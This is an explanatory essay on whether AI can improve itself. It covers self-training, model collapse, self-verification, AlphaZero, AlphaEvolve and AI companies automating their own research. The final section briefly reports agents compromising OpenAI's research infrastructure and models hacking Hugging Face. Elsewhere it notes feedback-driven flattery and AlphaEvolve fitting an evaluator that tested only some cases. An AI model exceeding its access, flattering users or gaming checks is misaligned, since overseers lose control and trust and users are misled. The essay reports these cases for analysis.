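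They also tested this with the hidden programs. The learner saw only 16 bits but could search a growing set of programs. With the full set, averaging the predictions of every program that fitted gave 74.8% accuracy on the next 64 bits. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits got 54.4%. The comparison favours the search, because its candidates included the right program, information the network did not have. Giving shorter programs more weight, as in Solomonoff induction, lowered the search's accuracy to 65.4%. This fits poorly with the paper's recommendation of methods based on that idea, some of which Zenil helped develop.

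A verifier can add a fact about the world, as a laboratory does when it measures a melting point, so $D$ grows and the limit rises. It can also carry out a computation that the model can't do reliably by itself, as a proof checker does without measuring anything. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a model learning a great deal of new mathematics from a fixed set of axioms.

### Model collapse

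Self-training without selection can also make a model worse. A 2024 Nature paper by Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem, which researchers call model collapse. When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare things tend to disappear from the output, and it becomes more uniform.

Repeatedly fitting a bell curve shows how this happens. Take 100 numbers from a bell curve, calculate their mean and variance, and draw the next 100 numbers from a curve with that mean and variance. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. With $N$ numbers per round, the expected variance after $t$ rounds is:

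$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 numbers per round, the average variance after 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. With 10,000 numbers per round, it would be 99%. A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, keeps the average at its original level. But the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of the original, while a few runs with very large variances raise the average.

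Zenil and colleagues derive the same factor for separate items such as words, measuring diversity as the chance that two random draws differ. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words. If it is absent and the next model learns only the frequencies in that sample, the word never reappears.

The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that adding synthetic data to it, instead of replacing it, avoids collapse. Suppose each round in the bell-curve example adds its 100 numbers to a pool and fits the curve to the whole pool. The expected variance then falls by only one part in $100k^2$ in round $k$, and about 98% of it is left after 100 rounds.

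Zenil and colleagues show that, in a simple model without sampling noise, an initial error can disappear even if the original data makes up a shrinking share of the training mix. The error disappears completely if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains if they shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on web text combined with output from earlier models. This is closer to adding model output to the original data than to replacing that data each round, which leads to collapse. Keeping the original data prevents a decline, but to make the model better than its data, a developer also has to select the better answers.

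### When a model can check its own answers

A model can select the answers itself if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. The gap is large for people doing Sudoku, since checking a finished grid is much easier than solving the puzzle.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right. When the model checks them, it passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those it keeps is:

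$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2}=\frac{0.27}{0.41}\approx 66\%$$

Training on the kept answers could therefore improve the model, even though a third of them are wrong. On harder problems, where 5% of the model's answers are right, only 19% of the answers kept by the same checker would be right.

If training raised the model to 66% and the checker stayed as good, two more rounds would bring it to 90% and then over 97%. The checker is unlikely to stay as good, because the wrong answers that pass contain the mistakes it can't detect, and training makes those mistakes more common. Checking the answers with another model from the same family may not help much. Zenil and colleagues measured 26 language models and found that models from the same family departed from an ideal predictor in more similar ways than models from different families. They call this result exploratory.

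Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model can improve by checking its own answers. They used logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out which from their statements. Each puzzle has exactly one right answer, and adding people makes it harder.

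Google's Gemma 3 4B produced several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer several times. In the best single-round setup, an answer was accepted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and rejected as wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with an answer key instead of the model's verdicts. The table shows accuracy on test puzzles with two to eight people.

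| Training puzzles | Model's own verdicts | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Two or three people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Two or three people, then four or five | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report a gap of 8–13 percentage points between the two methods. The higher figure comes from comparing one stage of self-checking with two stages that include an answer key. When both methods use the same number of stages, the gap is about 6 points after one stage and 8.5 after two.

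Self-checking was good enough for the easy puzzles. When the model used its own verdicts in the first stage and the answer key only in the second, it also reached 53.3%. Repeating self-checked training on the easy puzzles helped less and less. After three rounds, the model scored between 40.4% and 44.1%, depending on how many favourable verdicts an answer needed in the last round. Choosing the best setting requires puzzles with known answers, which a fully closed loop would not have.

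In another version, the model revised its answers using its own feedback, and the size of the model made a big difference. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with this method, close to the 53.6% it reached with one round of training on the answer key. The smallest model, with a billion weights, stayed at 7.8% and often turned right answers into wrong ones.

Gains were also smaller on ordinary maths. After training on 20,000 open-ended questions, Gemma 3 4B improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on one standard set of maths problems, but its score on another fell very slightly. Many of the training questions have no answer that a program can check, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from incorrect verdicts.

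### Models that write their own exercises

The questions in Qi and colleagues' experiments came from outside the model, but in *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own. They started with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes maths questions, and the Solver answers each one several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct. As *Questioning the Questions* (2026) explains, the Challenger's reward depends on the share of attempts that give this answer, and is highest when the share is one half. Repeating questions lowers the reward. The system keeps questions for which the share is close to one half and trains the Solver to give the most common answer.

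Suppose the Solver answers 12 five times in ten attempts, 15 three times and 18 twice. The Challenger gets the top reward for the question, and the Solver trains on 12 as the right answer. Nothing in the loop checks that 12 is right, or even that the question makes sense. The method can still work if the Solver's wrong answers are scattered, because the most common answer is then right more often than a single attempt, but if most attempts share a mistake, training reinforces it.

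*R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, gained 6.49 points on maths tests and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. A base model has not yet learned to follow instructions, so part of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly.

Using a second model from a different family may help. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) added Llama 3.2 3B as another Solver and rewarded the Challenger for questions on which the Solvers disagreed. Scores on three sets of harder maths problems were 1.34 points higher on average than with R-Zero. However, the new version also had an extra round of Challenger training, so the second model may not account for the whole gain.

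*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added an outside check. One model both proposes and solves tasks about short computer programs. A Python interpreter runs each program on a given input to find the true output. The model must work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. Because of the interpreter's check, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes Absolute Zero as "grounded" and R-Zero as "ungrounded".

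If the model solves a task in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model earns a reward of 0.75 for proposing a task it solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one it solves in six. It earns nothing for tasks it always or never solves, so training does not push the model to propose impossible ones.

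The model trained only on these programming tasks, but it also got better at maths. Average maths scores rose by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion weights and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code. Larger models gained more. Across maths and coding together, code-specialised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

"Zero data" in both papers' full titles refers only to the exercises. The models had already trained on a huge amount of human text, and for Absolute Zero, people also chose the programming language, the types of task and the rewards.

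The resulting skill also has limits. Qi and colleagues tested the two released 7-billion-weight models on their logic puzzles. The models solved 5.1% and 8.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventionally trained model of the same size, solved 18.1%. The models started from different versions, so this isn't a fair comparison of training methods, but it shows that a model can do fairly well at maths after this training and still solve very few logic puzzles.

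### Gains that appear without any training

Some reported gains may be noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same tests as trained copies, so any change in its results had to be noise. They tested it twice on 200 maths problems, taking one answer per problem each time. The model appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. Much of this noise came from servers processing requests in batches, which slightly alters the calculations. In another comparison, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

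A common test for new abilities has a similar fault. It counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeded at least once. With 128 attempts per problem, even the untrained model seemed to gain 7 of 25 hard problems. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of its attempts has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. Luck alone would make such a problem look newly solvable about a quarter of the time.

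Xu and colleagues therefore combined 11 tests of the untrained model, totalling 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each trained model did better. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B for three rounds, each starting from 256 problems, and tested them on 60 problems from AIME, a US maths competition. The table gives the results of every run except two of the three that used majority vote as a reward. A "hard" problem is one that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

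| Answers used for training | Change in accuracy (points) | Hard problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, chosen by majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Its own, chosen with an answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Its own, with majority vote as a reward | +1.6 | 1 |
| A larger model's, chosen with an answer key | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

In the second row, which comes from a single run, even a perfect checker did little to improve results on the hard problems. This is probably because it can only choose among the model's own answers, which are almost never right on hard problems. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could supply right answers that the smaller one rarely produced.

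Self-training also caused losses that didn't show in the average. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the model trained with the answer key gained 5.6 points on average but could no longer reliably solve 106 problems it had solved before. The model trained with majority voting lost 88. An untrained model tested the same number of times would appear to lose about 8. Xu and colleagues chose these problems because losses would be easy to detect, so the figures don't indicate how much a model normally forgets.

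Using the majority vote as a reward was unstable, and in all three AIME runs the model eventually began repeating itself endlessly. Monitoring only the accuracy of the majority vote would have missed this in one run, where that accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% on the training problems while the share of test answers cut off for being too long rose from 47% to 96%.

These experiments were small, with about 270 updates to an adapter on one model, and much longer training could have different effects.

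### New abilities or sharper ones

Researchers disagree about whether training of this kind gives a model new abilities or only sharpens existing ones. Sharpening means making a model more likely to give right answers that it could already produce occasionally. The usual way to tell the two apart is to compare pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt, with pass@$k$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success in each attempt is $p$, then:

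$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its average pass@32 falls from 97% to 50%. Training has made the model more useful to someone who wants one answer but less useful to someone who can check 32.

Several results fit the sharpening view. Qi and colleagues found that self-checking could improve pass@1 while pass@32 stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Yue and colleagues that original models outperformed models trained with reinforcement learning and a verifier when both had many attempts. In Xu and colleagues' own experiments, when a self-trained model newly solved a problem in most of its attempts, the original model had always solved that problem at least once. But they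 also cite Liu and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can add new abilities if it continues long enough.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so it could in principle produce any proof by luck. If "new" means previously impossible, no training can add a new ability. In practice, researchers have to choose how many failed attempts count as inability, and a model that fails to solve a problem in 128 attempts may solve it in 10,000.

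Sharpening can also have a much larger effect than the word suggests. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. Before training, the model could already produce each step, but it was very unlikely to complete the proof in a few thousand attempts.

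The short experiments by Qi, Xu and their colleagues therefore support sharpening as a description of their own results, but they don't establish a limit on longer training with a reliable verifier. Xu and colleagues' test included only ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Training on the larger model's answers improved five of these in at least one run, and self-training improved two. That difference is too small to rule out chance.

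## Results that were in no training set

Those self-training experiments used test problems that people had already solved, so doing better on them doesn't show that AI can produce anything new to people. Some researchers doubt that a system trained on human records ever could.

### The argument that AI looks backward

Felin and Holweg (2024), who both work at business schools, set out this doubt in detail in *Theory Is All You Need*. They describe AI's approach to knowledge as "largely backward-looking and imitative". In their account, a language model turns one way of saying something into another. It can write sentences that nobody has written before, but these repackage existing knowledge, and anything newer is a fluke of random sampling.

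Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. Someone asks it about Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the sun. Nearly all the texts, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to the popular textbooks, put the Earth at the centre, and Ptolemy's system predicted the movements of the planets remarkably well. According to Felin and Holweg, the model's only measure of truth is how often a claim appears, so it would call Galileo deluded. It would much more readily accept the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose writings on the subject were popular.

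"Theory Is All You Need" extends the argument to any learner whose beliefs are only as strong as the evidence for them, a condition it calls data-belief symmetry. In the late 1800s, the evidence was against human flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. In 1903, Samuel Langley's attempts failed in front of large audiences. Later that year, the Wright brothers flew. Their belief that flight was possible went beyond the data, and their theory divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They used the theory to choose experiments, which produced data that nobody had before.

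Some of this fits what current models do, such as answering from Vietnam's old map after learning the new one. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) likewise traces the strengths and weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in the training data. But when the Vietnamese questions included a date, models usually answered from the new map, so frequency alone doesn't determine the answer.

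The flight example is also weaker than it looks. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a seeming delusion that came true, and many others did not. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal shared the Wrights' belief and died in a flight attempt in 1896. The belief led the Wrights to experiment, but it took the experiments to show that they were right. Felin and Holweg mention that a language model can't run experiments. This seems to me the most important step in their argument, because a developer can remove that limitation by connecting the model to something that tests its ideas.

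Other parts of Felin and Holweg's case have dated. They cite model collapse as evidence that models only mirror text, but it is weak evidence about a system that keeps only outputs that pass a test. They also cite François Chollet's ARC puzzles as a challenge that AI had not met, but GPT-6 Astra has since done well on the successor, ARC-AGI-3. They do, however, limit their claims to AI as of 2024 and allow that later systems might imitate the kind of reasoning they describe.

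### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton agree with much of the diagnosis in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that a system that had learned to reason from texts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one that had learned from texts of 300 years ago might have used Newton's laws. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton warn that without contact with the world, an AI system will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

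The two papers disagree about the remedy. Felin and Holweg think new knowledge needs a human kind of theorising, while Silver and Sutton think AI can get it by acting and learning from the consequences. Silver and Sutton want systems that learn over months or years instead of single conversations, with "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after an action. For example, if an expert scores cake recipes only by reading them, the system can never find one that is better than the expert realises, but it can if someone bakes the cakes and reports how they taste.

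An example from language-based AI is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Silver also has a stake in that argument, since he left DeepMind to found an AI company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Grounded rewards can mislead, too. The paper lists "likes" among its useful signals, and these are very close to the thumbs-up votes that OpenAI suspects made ChatGPT more flattering. Silver and Sutton propose using people's feedback to correct a badly chosen reward, but that would not have helped much in ChatGPT's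 case, because users enjoyed the flattery.

### How AlphaZero made its own data

Silver had already helped build DeepMind's AlphaZero, a game-playing program rather than a language model, which learned without any human examples. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess and a network with random weights, then had it play against itself.

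For each position, the network produces a probability for every possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the result, $v$, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on moves that look promising. The share of simulations that start with each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program picks its move from these. When the game ends, the rules determine the true result, $z$. Training then reduces this penalty:

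$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives two moves 50% each and estimates the result at 0.2. The search tries the first move 200 times and the second 600 times, and the player goes on to win. The first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, so training raises the estimate. The second term pulls the move probabilities towards 25% and 75%. The next search therefore starts from a better guess and produces even better targets for training the network.

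AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with scoring rules designed by people. AlphaZero won 28 and drew the other 72, though it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it had found the 12 most common human openings for itself. According to Silver and Sutton, it also found new strategies that changed how people play. The same method worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi, with separate training for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program that was both general and strong.

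None of the 44 million games AlphaZero learned from came from a human record, so the claim that a system can't get beyond such records is wrong, at least for chess. However, the rules of chess determine the winner of every game, so AlphaZero could learn all it needed by working out their consequences. The Wrights had no such rules from which to work out whether a wing would lift. Silver and Sutton concede that systems like AlphaZero did well in simulators with precise rewards but did not extend to open-ended problems.

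### The programs that AlphaEvolve keeps

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), combines a language model with an automatic test. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. The system puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and Gemini proposes changes. The system then runs each new program, scores it with the evaluator, and adds the best correct programs to the database for later rounds. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, it also keeps programs that differ in features such as length.

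Its best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary way of multiplying two 4-by-4 tables takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. To multiply larger tables, a program can divide them into 4-by-4 grids of blocks and use the method again on the blocks. For tables with $n$ rows, the number of multiplications is then:

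$$48^{\log_4 n} = n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.792}$$

Strassen's method gives an exponent of about 2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the new method uses $48^5$, or about 255 million, multiplications, which is about 10% fewer than the 282 million in Strassen's. Additions and moving data also take time.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 table sizes, matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. The lectures call the 48-step method the first of its kind. Anyone can check that the method is correct by multiplying out the symbols, but would have to search decades of papers to confirm that it was the first.

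The discovery is a program and the list of steps it produced, so people can use the method without Gemini. The loop does not change Gemini's weights, so a fresh copy of the same model could not be expected to give the method from memory. A later version could learn it from papers about the result, as it would any human discovery.

#### What people contributed

A result from August 2026 shows roughly how much people and an AI system each contributed. Mathematicians don't know the lowest possible exponent for multiplying very large matrices (tables of numbers). *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers used an approach that people had developed over 40 years, in which any set of numbers that meets certain conditions proves a limit.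 They reformulated the search so that it could adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000, and wrote a new program to run it, which lowered the limit by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the program, bringing the total reduction to 0.000162, so about 40% of the gain came from AlphaEvolve's changes.

The researchers could rigorously check the final numbers against the conditions, so they did not have to trust AlphaEvolve's changes. The gain is theoretical. Even for tables with a million rows, it would cut the work by only about 0.2% if nothing else changed.

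People also have to decide what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered hidden constraints only after seeing results. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the prompt specified a construction that worked for every whole number, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all perfect squares, but its program was right for only some of the other numbers. In some runs, it found a working solution without identifying the mathematical principle behind it.

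Felin and Holweg reply to results like these that choosing the right problem is a higher skill than solving one. They argue that people supplied the hypotheses for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That fairly describes AlphaEvolve too. But replying this way means giving up the stronger claim that AI can't produce new knowledge, since the 48-step method couldn't have been in the training data when nobody knew it.

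### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the larger claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

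An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts this with OpenAI's claim in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. That effort used a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, whereas nearly all the October results came from one agent and one prompt. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the work on the Riemann zeta function was one of the exceptions to the usual procedure, and people edited the write-up to make it more readable.

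#### Which proofs a computer has checked

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That is about 156 of the 372 if each family has one main result. The title's figure of 719 is lower because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after a sign error was found in a proof. It also revised 14 others. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean version may contain errors.

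A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than one written in prose, but someone still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the manuscript's claim. Suppose a theorem is about all numbers with a certain property, but a mistake in the definition means that no number has it. Lean would still accept the proof, even though the theorem would be empty. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is important or has already been proved.

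#### What outsiders have confirmed

Reports disagree about whether the independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted confirmed its results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the panel confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times reports that the panel described the batch as including solutions to hundreds of open questions but had not endorsed the findings. The second account is more plausible, because checking a major result usually takes specialists months or years. The Free Press Journal also described the claims as not independently verified. Because checking is slow, a shortage of outside verdicts by mid-November would be only weak evidence against the results.

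The mathematician Andrew Sutherland separately advised treating claims that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. A proof can be correct even if this account of its origin is wrong. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and a prompt that contained a key idea would reduce the credit the model deserves.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run gave models a fixed budget to solve open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the best model solved 2 of 68, or about 3%. OpenAI's figures suggest a rate of about 9%, if each family answers one problem. These rates don't show that either model is better, because the problems and budgets differed, and two successes in 68 would fit a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. Both rates suggest that models fail on most of the open problems people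 give them. OpenAI's results are still remarkable if a good part of its proofs hold up, because a few hundred successes are valuable when a computer or a specialist can identify the correct proofs.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

It is harder to tell who found something when the model has been working from other people's research. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A Copenhagen group then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its unpublished findings with Claude.

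Both accounts can be true, since Claude could have contributed a real step to work that relied mainly on the group's findings. It could also have only reworded those findings, which is all that Felin and Holweg would expect of it. Laboratory tests of the enzymes can't show which happened, because a correct result would look the same either way.

One way to find out would be to run the same model many times with and without the group's material in its context. If it reached the finding in eight of ten runs with the material and in none without it, the material would have been essential, but it might have stated the answer outright or only provided clues. To tell which, someone would have to compare what the group had shared with what Claude added and check which came first. They could also give the material to a specialist who had not worked on the system and see whether the missing step was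 obvious.

The group's findings were not in the published literature, so searching it would not help. A result can therefore be absent from every training set and journal even though a few people have known about it for years. One laboratory's unpublished idea could also enter a later model's weights if a company trains on users' conversations. Another laboratory might then receive the idea as the model's own suggestion, without knowing where it came from.

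### Where checking is cheap

Mathematics and computing have produced many of the clearest results, partly because a wrong answer there wastes so little time. AlphaZero played about 1,400 games of chess a second in training, and the outcome of each was certain under the rules. A laboratory that runs week-long experiments one after another completes 52 a year. The table lists typical waits for an outcome, which vary widely within each field.

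| Kind of result | What checks it | Typical wait | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Under a second | Whether a stronger opponent would win |
| Programs | Running them on tests | Seconds to hours | Cases the tests left out |
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | Seconds to hours | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Written proofs | Specialists | Months to years | Errors the specialists missed |
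| Enzymes and materials | Laboratory experiments | Days to months | Whether they work outside the laboratory |
| Medical treatments | Trials on patients | Years | Rare or late side effects |
| Forecasts | The event itself | Until it happens | Whether the forecaster was lucky |

The effort needed to check results can differ within a single field. Writing a proof in Lean may take far longer than checking it, so a mathematical result with no Lean version still has to wait for specialists. For the same reason, the generation-verification gap helps a model most on problems where somebody has already built the checker.

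A simulator can speed up work in the slower fields. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system looking for stronger materials could use a simulator's measurements. But the system could find materials that appear strong only because of an error in the simulator, just as AlphaEvolve found programs that were right for the numbers its evaluator tested. The simulator could reduce thousands of candidates to a few dozen, which laboratories would still have to make.

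The wait for some results can't be shortened. Silver and Sutton also suggest rewarding a system for reducing carbon dioxide in the air, but the effect of any one action would take years to appear and would be mixed with the effects of everything else people did. Forecasts have a further problem, because one outcome is little evidence of a system's skill. A system that is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions needs about 200 independent forecasts to show reliably that it isn't guessing. Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so forecasts for 200 companies in the same month provide much less evidence than 200 independent forecasts would.

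## AI companies using AI to build the next model

AI companies now give their models much of the development work that can be checked quickly. A program can time a piece of training code in minutes, for example, but finding out whether an idea improves a large model may take an expensive training run. Some companies also expect to hand over the work that takes longer to check.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, calls the end point "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic piece, as writing that each version of Claude could come from the one before it "without human involvement". Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

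OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets the goal of an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar call, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

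People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in conflicting ways. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, note that some people count any feedback from one model to the next, while others require progress that keeps speeding up or a process that runs without people. Recursive self-improvement has already begun under the loosest definition, but even the companies don't claim that it meets the strictest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also includes models that revise their answers, adapt their harness or train on their own data. The companies' claims are mainly about AI systems doing AI research.

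### From one model to the next

Suppose a company wants to train models with less computing power. A researcher gives an AI agent this goal, and the agent writes code, runs experiments on small models and reports which changes helped. Other copies of the same model look for bugs, and people review the results. The changes that pass these checks go into the code and data for the next large training run, which produces a new set of weights. The model that did the work keeps its old weights, and its successor can benefit from the improved method without being able to describe it.

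In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this help. The paper also lists systems that rewrite their own harness. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, builds a collection of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps agents according to their scores on coding tests. Parts of its search process stay fixed.

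People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the text its coding agents produce is high-level planning. People also stop training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

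Restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow research overall. On 7 August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models.

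### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of this work their models do. All of the figures in the table are self-reported.

| Measure | Latest figure | How the company got it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code added to Anthropic's codebase | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines merged into production that records attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026 | A Claude model's ratings of kinds of task |
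| Claude's success in open-ended coding sessions | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model's verdicts |
| Output of Anthropic researchers, compared with having no AI | About 4 times, March 2026 | Median estimate in a poll of 130 staff |
| Agents' working time at OpenAI per human workday | 3.1 eight-hour days, August 2026 | Total running time of agents |

Claude's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits before February 2025. The later figure of 80% is probably a slight underestimate, because the records miss some of Claude's lines and the remaining 20% includes code that other programs generated. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

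The 26% comes from an index with six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 5, at which the AI would work by itself to find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use. Claude did not reach level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

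To build the index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July records into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude analyzed how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, possibly too leniently.

The increase from under 1% in February also depends on where the levels are divided. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds of all the work was at level 3. A modest reduction in supervision could move much of that work to level 4 without making the research any faster.

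OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours. Longer tasks presumably needed at least as much help.

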